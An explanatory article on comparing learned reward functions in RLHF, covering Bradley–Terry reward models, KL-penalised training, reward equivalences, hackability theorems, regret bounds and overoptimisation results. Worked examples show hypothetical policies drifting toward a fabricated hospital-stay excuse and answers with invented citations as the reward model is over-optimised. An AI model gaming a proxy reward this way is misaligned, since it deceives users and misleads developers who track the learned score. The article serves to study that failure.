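# How to compare learned reward functions in reinforcement learning from human feedback

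## What a learned reward is and what it means to evaluate one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down satisfactorily as a formula, such as giving tactful or helpful answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes or each answer a language model writes. Training then adjusts the system until its behaviour earns high numbers. In chess, for example, the rule is easy to state. In RLHF, people instead compare pairs of behaviours and mark the better one, and developers fit a reward function to those marks and train the system to score highly on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method from early work on control problems to language models, where the release of ChatGPT made it widely known.

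A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network trained on human comparisons. The true reward is the function that would express what people want. In a test problem such as a maze, researchers write the true reward themselves and can compare the reward model with it. For a language model they rarely have the true reward, but the trained system will still follow the reward model where the two differ.

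### From comparisons to a trained policy

Before learning a reward, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and people compare them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer recommends a polite acknowledgement and drafts a short apology with a new deadline. The rejected answer tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The three public training sets that Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) considered in *Rufus-Air* for a model they trained at Amazon each contain between 38,459 and 112,052 such pairs.

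The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). People supply choices, though, so fitting the model requires an assumption about how numbers turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives the polite answer 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. Since σ(2.0 − 0.5) is about 0.82, the model predicts that about 82 of 100 labellers would choose the polite answer. One way to derive this Bradley–Terry formula is to assume that a labeller perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger sum, where the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. This treats labels as the underlying reward plus noise, so it does not describe a labeller who is consistently misled by confident prose.

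Fitting means choosing the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for one pair as log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred))). For the numbers above, the loss is 0.20. If the labeller had chosen the curt answer, the loss would have been 1.70, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other and eventually reversed their order.

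This loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to the student's question changes no predicted choice. Zeng and colleagues note that preference data generally don't determine a unique reward function unless the reward of some reference answer is fixed. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over their three collections and found that preferred answers averaged 17.06 in one and −4.23 in another. They warn against ranking the collections by these averages, because Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero point across datasets.

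In the last stage the reward model is fixed and the language model changes. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions; for a language model it is the set of probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. Training raises the policy's average reward and charges it for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is

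E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on answers that the reference policy seldom gives. The reason for the penalty, in Lambert's account, is that the reward model is at best a proxy for the real objective, and training against a proxy for too long makes results worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the cost: a policy tied to its starting point explores less.

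The best policy under this objective has a closed form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). A hypothetical third answer to the student's question illustrates the formula. It is a long, apologetic letter that makes up a hospital stay. The reference policy almost never writes this letter, so labellers never saw it, but the reward model gives it 4.0 because it learned that labellers prefer apologetic letters. The true rewards below are also hypothetical.

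| Answer | Reference policy | Learned reward | True reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite apology | 50% | 2.0 | 1 | 73% | 2% |
| Curt excuse | 49% | 0.5 | 0 | 16% | under 1% |
| Invented hospital stay | 1% | 4.0 | −1 | 11% | 98% |

With the heavier penalty, the policy mostly moves from the curt answer to the polite one, while with the lighter penalty it gives the fabricated letter nearly every time. Both columns use the same reward model, which correctly ranks the pair that people actually compared. The harm done by an error in a reward model therefore depends on the reference policy and β as well as on the error. Since the formula depends on r and β only through r/β, quadrupling every learned reward would have the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 0.25.

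Developers of commercial systems usually repeat these stages. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep revising the preference data and the reward models as the policy changes.

### Learned rewards beside rewards checked by a program

Much of the reinforcement learning for language models now uses no reward model. When a program can check an answer, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests, developers use the result as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence, to which RLVR is the newest addition. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only checkable prompts, which avoided the risk that noise from a reward model would overwhelm the training signal.

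Learned rewards are still used where no such check exists. Chang and colleagues trained their model in eight stages, the last of which was RLHF with an openly available reward model. The reinforcement-learning stages began with mathematics and coding, where rewards are hardest to game, and introduced more gameable rewards later so that the policy had less time to exploit them. The final stage raised the model's win rate on a set of hard open-ended prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, with another language model as the judge. The team left instruction-following and tool-use prompts out of that stage because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met complicated constraints.

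Several developers have also changed the form of the learned reward. For tasks without a checker, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer, compares it with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new answer wins. The developers convert that confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, and instead has the policy network itself grade answers using written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both the network's grading and its answers, so the reward function changes during training, and it is less clear which function to compare with the true reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a related arrangement, called "semi-verifiable", in which a judge model gives a yes-or-no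 verdict on each criterion in a rubric and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts.

Program checks do not remove the problem of comparison either, because a reward based on them is also a proxy, with different kinds of errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that unit tests cover only some of what a program should do, and that mathematical checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer.

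Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues mention filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

### States, actions, return and regret

Most of the theory of reward comparison uses the Markov decision process, a more general setting than a chatbot answering a prompt. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. An agent in a state s, such as a square in a maze, takes an action a. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that step, and the agent continues from s′. An initial state distribution gives the probability of starting in each state.

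A discount factor γ, a number usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. The return depends on chance through the starting state, the transitions and often the policy itself, so a policy's value is its expected return. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) writes the value of a policy π as J(π) and the expected return from a particular state s onwards as V^π(s). A reward function's policy ordering ranks all policies by J, and a policy at the top is optimal.

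Regret is the true value lost by using one policy instead of a better one. If J is the value under the true reward, π* an optimal policy for the true reward and π the policy that training on the reward model produced, then

regret = J(π*) − J(π).

The table gives a small example. The best policy always writes the polite apology and has a true value of 1. The reference policy has a true value of 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49, so its regret is 0.51. Training with β = 1 reduces the regret to 0.38, but training with β = 0.25 raises it to 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. Regret has the same units as the true reward, so doubling that reward doubles the regret, and a regret of 0.38 means little unless we know the possible range.

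A language model that answers one prompt is the one-step case. The prompt x is the state, the whole answer y is the action, and then the episode ends, so the transition dynamics and the discount have no effect. The return is r(x, y), and the policy's value is its average reward over prompts and answers. Shang and colleagues use this setting, known as a bandit problem, for their theory. *DéjàQ* (2026) instead treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, and the next state is the text so far with that token appended. The two descriptions agree if the only reward arrives after the last token and γ is 1, the value *Step 3.5 Flash* reports, because the return over all the tokens then equals the reward of the finished answer. The one-step description no longer fits once a model uses tools. When the model sends a query to a search engine, the next state depends on the results, so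 transition dynamics matter again.

### Two questions and the usual answers

One can compare a learned reward with the true reward or with another learned reward. The first comparison is the one that matters for safety, but it requires something to stand for the true reward. Gleave and colleagues observe that test problems usually supply the true reward, and that benchmark builders can otherwise train a substitute on a large body of human data. Anyone with two reward models can make the second comparison. They also suggest clustering reward models and trusting the larger clusters more, since several methods arrived at a similar result. That inference is weaker when the methods learned from the same labellers, because they would share the labellers' mistakes.

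A distance between reward functions also needs a scale. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay on the foundations of the field, raises two questions about this scale. The first is how similar two reward functions must be before it is acceptable to maximise one in place of the other, and the second is whether the loss grows smoothly or suddenly as they become less similar. Regret provides a unit for answering such questions.

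Researchers have mostly judged learned rewards in four ways. Held-out accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons not used in training in which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest, and it is evidence only about answers like those in the test set. Trial training, or the rollout method, means training a policy on the learned reward and observing what it does. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result could come from either the reward or the training. Inspection means examining the reward model itself, as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) did by tracing which parts of an input drive the score and by altering inputs to see how the score changes. Numerical distance is the sum of the squared differences between two reward functions at every step.

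The choice of evaluation method often depends on how much work each one takes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures how well the learned reward and the true reward agree in ranking a set of trajectories. Training policies on the learned reward was possible in principle, but the researchers judged that it would take too much computation for their long tasks. Measuring the numerical distance between two rewards takes even less work, since it requires neither labels nor training. But Skalse and colleagues show that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart by this measure and still rank every policy identically, or arbitrarily close together and rank the policies in opposite order.

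## When two different reward functions amount to the same goal

The numerical distance that Skalse and colleagues criticised is misleading because reward functions with different numbers can express the same goal. A designer can change every number without changing the ranking of policies. Positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution all preserve this ranking. If the states, actions, transition dynamics and discount factor stay fixed, every other change that preserves it is a combination of these three.

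### Positive scaling

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A return is a sum of rewards, so scaling by 10 multiplies every return, and therefore every policy's value, by 10. Policies with values of 3 and 2 would then have values of 30 and 20, so their ranking stays the same. A negative multiplier would reverse the ranking, and a multiplier of zero would make all policies equal.

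Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change how policies rank by expected return, but it may change the outcome of training with a KL penalty, because that outcome depends on r/β, the ratio of the reward to the penalty coefficient. Two reward models that differ only in scale represent the same goal, but a developer who swaps one for the other has to rescale β by the same factor to get the same result.

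### Potential shaping

Potential shaping comes from attempts to make training faster. An agent that earns its only reward at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers add small rewards for progress, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a bicycle that loses 1 with every step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. With no discounting, a bicycle that moves back and forth forever therefore collects more than one that reaches the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a learning agent for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its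 starting point.

The remedy, from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), is to subtract the bonus for a step towards the goal when the agent steps back. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the reward is 2 for a step forward and −4 for a step back. The round trip totals −2, as it did before the change.

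To see why this works for any potential, add up the extra rewards over n steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum keeps only its two ends. When γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and on nothing the agent does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the result as

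J₂(π) = J₁(π) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's values before and after shaping. Every policy loses the same amount, so the ranking stays put.

When γ is 1, discounting does not shrink the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) toward zero as n grows. In the slides, Klassen therefore requires every trajectory to reach a final state that has zero potential and is followed by no rewards.

This condition matters when we add a constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, this is potential shaping with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) everywhere, as Gleave and colleagues note. In a task that does end, a positive constant favours longer episodes. For example, if a language model treats each token as an action, a bonus of 0.01 per token adds 5 to a 500-token answer but only 0.5 to a 50-token answer. The bonus therefore changes the goal by rewarding length, which is a familiar problem.

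Two rewards that differ by shaping can differ in how easy they are to learn from. Klassen notes that if the potential Φ(s) is the best value attainable from s, the best attainable value under the shaped reward is zero in every state. The best action then earns zero on average and every worse action earns less, so the agent can find the best action without looking ahead. Finding this potential is about as hard as solving the original task, so in practice designers guess at it. For a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

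### S′-redistribution

S′-redistribution is any change to a reward function that moves reward between the possible next states (S′) but keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same. Suppose a robot tries to step forward, succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips back with probability 0.2. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome. Another gives 0 for success and 5 for a slip. The expected reward for attempting the step is 1 under both, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the robot cannot influence the outcome once it has chosen the action.

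A policy's value is a sum over states and actions. Each term is the expected reward for taking an action in a state, multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. S′-redistribution changes neither factor, so each policy keeps exactly the same value and therefore the same rank.

Unlike scaling and shaping, S′-redistribution depends on the transition dynamics. If the floor becomes so slippery that the robot slips half the time, the average reward for attempting the step is still 1 under one function but 2.5 under the other. A transition with probability zero doesn't affect any average, so its reward can be any number.

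### A world with two states

A minimal example has two states, A and B. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The reward function R1 gives a reward of 1 for arriving in B, which includes staying there. R2 is R1 after shaping with the potential Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. R3 gives a reward of −0.1 for arriving in B.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
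|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A→A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for A→B | 1 | 6 | −0.1 |
| Reward for B→A | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Reward for B→B | 1 | −4 | −0.1 |
| Return from A: go to B and stay | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Return from A: alternate between B and A | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.13 |
| Return from A: stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R2 ranks policies the same way as R1, even though it looks designed to keep an agent out of B, with a reward of −4 for every step spent there. Leaving B gives −10, and returning a step later gives only 6. An agent that goes to B and stays gets a return of 6 − 2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = 2, the same as under R1. If the agent starts in B instead, every return is 10 lower under R2 than under R1, which leaves the ranking unchanged. R3 reverses the ranking, so the best policy under R1 is the worst under R3.

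The Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, is misleading in both comparisons. Between R1 and R2 the differences over the four transitions are 0, 5, −10 and −5, so the distance is √150, about 12.2. Between R1 and R3 it is √2.42, about 1.56. R3 is therefore nearly eight times closer to R1 than R2 is, even though R2 has the same goal as R1 and R3 has the opposite one.

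### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions give the same policy ordering in an environment if and only if potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. Their theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the discount factor is strictly between 0 and 1, and that the agent can reach every state.

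The "if" half follows from the arguments above, since scaling multiplies all values by a positive number, shaping shifts them all equally, and S′-redistribution leaves them unchanged. The "only if" half is harder because it requires showing that no other kind of change preserves the goal. The proof relies mainly on a policy's visit counts, the expected discounted number of times the policy makes each transition. A policy's value is the sum of each transition's visit count times its reward, so value is linear in the counts.

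The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid region that extends in every direction the environment allows. If two linear functions rank every pair of points in such a region the same way, their contour lines are parallel, so one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling removes the multiple and shaping removes the constant, which leaves two reward functions that give every policy the same value. Skalse and Abate then count dimensions. The differences that don't affect any policy's value form a space with the same dimension as the space of differences that shaping and S′-redistribution produce together, so no other kind of change is needed.

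In the world with states A and B, a reward function has eight numbers, one for each combination of state, chosen action and next state. Four belong to impossible transitions, such as choosing A and landing in B, and S′-redistribution can set those freely. The two potentials account for two more, which leaves two numbers to determine the goal. With γ = 0.5, these are the gain from moving permanently from A to B and the gain from moving permanently from B to A. The gains are 2 and −2 under both R1 and R2, and −0.2 and 0.2 under R3. Two reward functions order the policies in this world the same way exactly when one pair of gains is a positive multiple of the other.

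### The same best policy, or the same ranking throughout

Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank other policies differently. Suppose R4 gives a reward of 2 for moving from A to B, 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise. Going to B and staying there is still best. But R4's gains are 3 and −2, which are not a multiple of R1's 2 and −2, so the two functions must rank some pair of policies differently. For an agent that starts in A, one such pair is a policy that alternates between A and B forever and a hesitant policy that moves to B with probability 0.6 at each step and stays once it gets there. Under R1, the alternating policy scores 1.33 and the hesitant one 1.5, while under R4 they score 2.67 and 2.25.

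Skalse and Abate also describe all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of one environment. These changes allow far more freedom. The new best attainable value of each state can be any number, as long as the rewards make each optimal action attain that number exactly and every other action fall short of it. The shortfall can be any size, so a reward function can have the right optimal policies and still make a catastrophic mistake only slightly worse than a trivial one.

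That freedom becomes dangerous when the best option is unavailable. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. When the agent can reach A, it goes there and nobody notices the error. If it can't reach A in deployment, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

A stricter requirement is that two reward functions have the same optimal policies under all transition dynamics. Scaling and shaping meet it because neither depends on the dynamics, but S′-redistribution in general does not. As Gleave and colleagues restate the 1999 result, for any term that is not potential shaping, there is some reward function and some environment in which no policy is optimal both before and after the term is added.

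Two reward functions can rank policies the same way in every environment and still differ by more than shaping and scaling, as Skalse and Abate show with a counterexample. One function gives a reward of 1 if a certain action leads back to the same state and 0.5 if it leads to a particular other state. The second function swaps these two values, and both give zero for everything else. Whatever the transition probabilities, the action's expected reward is either positive under both functions or zero under both, so both rank policies by how often they take that action. The scale factor between the two functions changes with the transition probabilities, so no single rescaling turns one into the other. To guarantee that two reward functions differ only by shaping and scaling, they must agree on how to rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state, including distributions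 that no policy could produce.

When a reward function will be used for training, agreement on the best policy is not enough. Training can stop early or get stuck, and RLHF penalizes departures from the reference policy, so the final policy is rarely optimal. Its quality depends on how the learned reward ranks suboptimal policies. Agreement across all dynamics also matters when the reward will be used outside the environment where it was learned.

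### Rewards for prompts and answers

In the one-step case of a language model, potential shaping means adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward of every answer to that prompt. This follows from Skalse and Abate's formula if the prompt is the starting state, the answer leads straight to a final state with potential zero, and Φ(x) = −f(x). The extra reward is then γ × 0 + f(x) = f(x). Every policy's value changes by the same amount, the average of f over the prompts, because the model does not choose its prompts.

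Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt x, such as 100 points for every answer to the student's question, doesn't change how answers to the same prompt compare, so held-out accuracy stays the same. It also doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to x by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Scaling the reward does change the trained policy, unless the penalty coefficient β is scaled by the same factor.

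Suppose one reward model scores two answers to an email prompt 2.0 and 0.5, and two answers to a coding prompt 1.0 and −1.0. A second model adds 10 to the email scores and subtracts 20 from the coding scores. The Euclidean distance between their scores is about 31.6, yet the two models would train identical policies. The choice between them can still matter for other purposes, such as filtering training data. A developer who keeps every answer that scores above 5 would keep none with the first model and both email answers with the second.

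The argument also holds only if the model cannot influence the prompts. In a multi-turn conversation, the user's next message depends partly on the model's last reply. If a reward model scores each turn separately and adds a bonus that depends on the conversation so far, the policy can get more reward by steering towards conversations with a large bonus. Shaping would not change the goal here, because at each turn it subtracts the potential it added before, but a bonus without that subtraction can.

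Scaling by a different factor for each prompt can also change which policy ranks higher. If we multiply the first model's email scores by 10 and leave its coding scores alone, the ranking of answers to each prompt stays the same. But suppose one policy gives the better email answer and the worse coding answer, and another does the reverse. With both prompts equally common, the policies average 0.5 and 0.75 under the original scores but 9.5 and 3 under the rescaled ones, so their ranking reverses.

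### Why exact agreement is too strict

Something similar can happen within a single prompt. The three answers to the student's question have true rewards of 1 for the polite apology, 0 for the curt excuse and −1 for the invented hospital stay. Suppose a learned reward gives them 1, 0.8 and −1. It ranks the answers correctly, and the best policy under it is also the best under the true reward. A policy that always writes the curt excuse has a true value of 0 and a learned value of 0.8. A policy that writes the polite apology 70% of the time and invents the hospital stay 30% of the time has a value of 0.4 under both rewards. Switching from the mixed policy to the curt one would raise the learned value and lower the true one.

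Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A learned reward function and the true one are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Increasing the learned value then never lowers the true value. One function may still treat two policies as equal where the other prefers one of them, so a learned reward might safely simplify the true reward by dropping some of its details without ever contradicting it.

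Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies the same way or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds for any transition dynamics.

The proof is short when policies may toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the two functions never rank a pair oppositely and neither gives all policies the same value. Then some policy is best under both functions, and some policy is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises from the minimum to the maximum under both functions, so any other policy ties with one mixture under the true reward and with one under the learned reward. If these two mixtures differ,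 the functions oppositely rank the policy and any mixture between them. In the example, the curt excuse ties with λ = 0.5 under the true reward and λ = 0.9 under the learned one, and λ = 0.7 gave the contradiction above. Since we assumed that the functions never rank a pair oppositely, the two values of λ must be equal for every policy, so the functions rank all policies alike.

The argument is harder for policies that keep no memory between steps, because a mixture of two such policies usually isn't memoryless itself. In a hallway, for example, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means choosing a direction once and sticking to it, which differs from choosing afresh at every step. Skalse, Howe and colleagues use visit counts, much as in the policy-ordering theorem, to prove more generally that the conclusion holds for any set of policies containing a small region in which every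 action probability can vary a little. It still holds when we consider only policies close to the best under the learned reward, or only nearly deterministic ones.

That restriction does not apply to a finite list of policies. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 under the true reward. A learned reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Wrong values for the rooms also make a learned reward hackable in some cases but not others. A learned reward of 1 for every room is unhackable when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the kitchen alone is then worth more than cleaning the other two rooms, but the learned reward ranks it lower.

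Even the safe cases stop being safe once the robot can act at random. Under the reward that ignores the kitchen, a policy that cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 and a policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0, although the kitchen policy is worth twice as much under the true reward. Language models are like the randomising robot because training adjusts the probabilities of their answers continuously.

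Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend using them to find a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. The recommendation is sensible, but their theorem alone is weak evidence of danger. They concede that their definition of unhackable rewards is arguably too strict, partly because it is symmetric. A policy with a low learned value and a high true value makes two rewards hackable, even if training would never find it. In their example, a dishwashing agent would have to stumble on a solution to climate change. Hackable rewards also do not always lead to harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards for several environments and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

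One response is to apply the definition to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to just two, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, to test whether optimisation has left the system worse than it began. The answer is clear in the original example of the student's email, where training raised the true value from 0.49 to 0.62 with β = 1 and lowered it to −0.97 with β = 0.25. But this check requires knowing the trained policy and its true value, which is much of what comparing reward functions was meant to avoid.

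The other response is to measure the size of the disagreement. Suppose the true rewards are still 1, 0 and −1, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives the curt excuse some number m between 0 and 1. The two functions are hackable for every m above zero, but the largest loss of true value from switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high is exactly m. With m = 0.001, that is 0.05% of the range between the worst policy and the best, and with m = 0.8 it is 40%. If the learned reward has all its signs reversed, the loss can be the whole range. The exact test puts all three learned rewards in one class. A graded distance should separate them, and it should also place R2 at distance zero from R1 and place R3 as far from R1 as possible.

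## What held-out accuracy and trial training can and cannot show

Neither held-out accuracy nor trial training measures how much the learned reward differs from the true one. Held-out accuracy is measured on a test set, but a trained policy writes answers unlike those in that set. Trial training shows how a policy behaves only in the setting of the trial.

### How test error limits regret

A low average error on a test set guarantees low regret if the policies that matter write roughly the same answers as the test set contains. The guarantee is easy to derive in the one-step case, where a policy gives one answer to each prompt. Let ε be the average absolute difference between learned and true reward over the test distribution. Let J(π) be a policy's true value and Ĵ(π) its value under the learned reward. Write π* for the best policy under the true reward and π̂ for the policy that training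 produced. Finally, suppose that neither policy gives any answer more than K times its probability in the test distribution. The regret is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

If training maximised the learned value, Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero. J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) is the average reward error over the answers that π* generates. Each answer's weight in this average is at most K times its weight in the test average, so the difference is at most Kε. Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most Kε for the same reason. The regret is the sum of these three differences, so it is at most 2Kε.

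The argument's only assumption about training is that the learned reward ranks π̂ at least as high as π*. The bound therefore also covers a policy trained with a KL penalty if it meets that condition. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound with a similar constant K for tasks with many steps.

On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.01 with K = 2 limits the regret to 0.04. With K = 1,000 the limit is 20, which is uninformative because the regret can't exceed 1.

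Held-out accuracy is a weaker measurement than ε because it counts the pairs a reward model orders wrongly but ignores the size of each mistake. The learned reward that gave the curt excuse 0.8 instead of 0 still ordered all three answers to the student correctly, so its accuracy was perfect. Shang and colleagues criticise ranking accuracy for treating all wrong orderings as equally harmful, and cite several studies in which it often correlated poorly with the trained language model's performance.

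### Why optimisation makes K large

Training raises the probability of answers the reward model scores highly. Under a KL penalty of strength β, an answer with learned reward r has its probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). If the test answers come from the reference policy and the learned rewards for a prompt span a range of 1, then K, the largest ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability in the test distribution, can approach e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Long answers make such ratios easy to reach, because the changes to each token's probability multiply. A policy that makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely makes the whole answer nearly 14,000 times as likely. Best-of-N sampling has a smaller effect, since it cannot make any answer more than N times as likely.

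Training also raises the probability of high-scoring answers, whether they are good or their scores are too high. The reward model's errors on these answers are therefore a biased sample of its errors overall.

Suppose one in 10,000 answers from the reference policy has a flaw, such as an invented citation, that the reward model scores as a strength. Flawed answers have a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1, and both rewards are 0.5 for all other answers. The average error is 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001. About one test pair in 5,000 contains a flawed answer, so a test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about two such pairs.

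At β = 0.1, the flawed answers have a total weight of 0.0001 × e^10 (about 2.2) and the others have 0.9999 × e^5 (about 148.4), so flawed answers get about 1.5% of the probability. At β = 0.05, the weights are 0.0001 × e^20 (about 48,500) and 0.9999 × e^10 (about 22,000), so flawed answers get about 69%.

| | Reference policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flawed answer | 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
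| Average learned reward | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Average true reward | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.06 | 5.7 |
| K | 1 | 146 | about 6,900 |
| Limit on regret, 2Kε | 0.0002 | 0.029 | 1.4 |

Halving β squares the factor by which optimisation favours a flawed answer over an ordinary one, from 148 to about 22,000. A developer who tracked only the learned reward would see it improve from 0.51 to 0.84 while the true reward fell from 0.49 to 0.16. The best possible true reward is 0.5, so the actual regret is 0.007 at β = 0.1 and 0.34 at β = 0.05. The bound of 1.4 in the last column is useless because it is larger than any regret this example allows.

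A large K removes the guarantee but does not by itself make the policy worse. If the answers that became 6,900 times as likely had deserved their high scores, the policy would have improved. Experiments are needed to show whether real reward models fail in this way.

### The decline in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early measurement of this decline. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90% of these pairs and held out the rest. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and measured the policy's gold reward throughout.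 The gold reward rose at first and then fell while the small model's score kept rising, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. The gain in gold reward followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, although its formula probably fails very close to the starting point. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and the formula then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10). The hypothetical policy at β = 0.05 has a divergence of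 5.7, near the lower end of that range.

Gao and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. If the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, then some answers score highly partly because of the noise. When the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in gold reward. This slows the rise in gold reward but never reverses it. The fall in gold reward more likely comes from answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to prefer length. The policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

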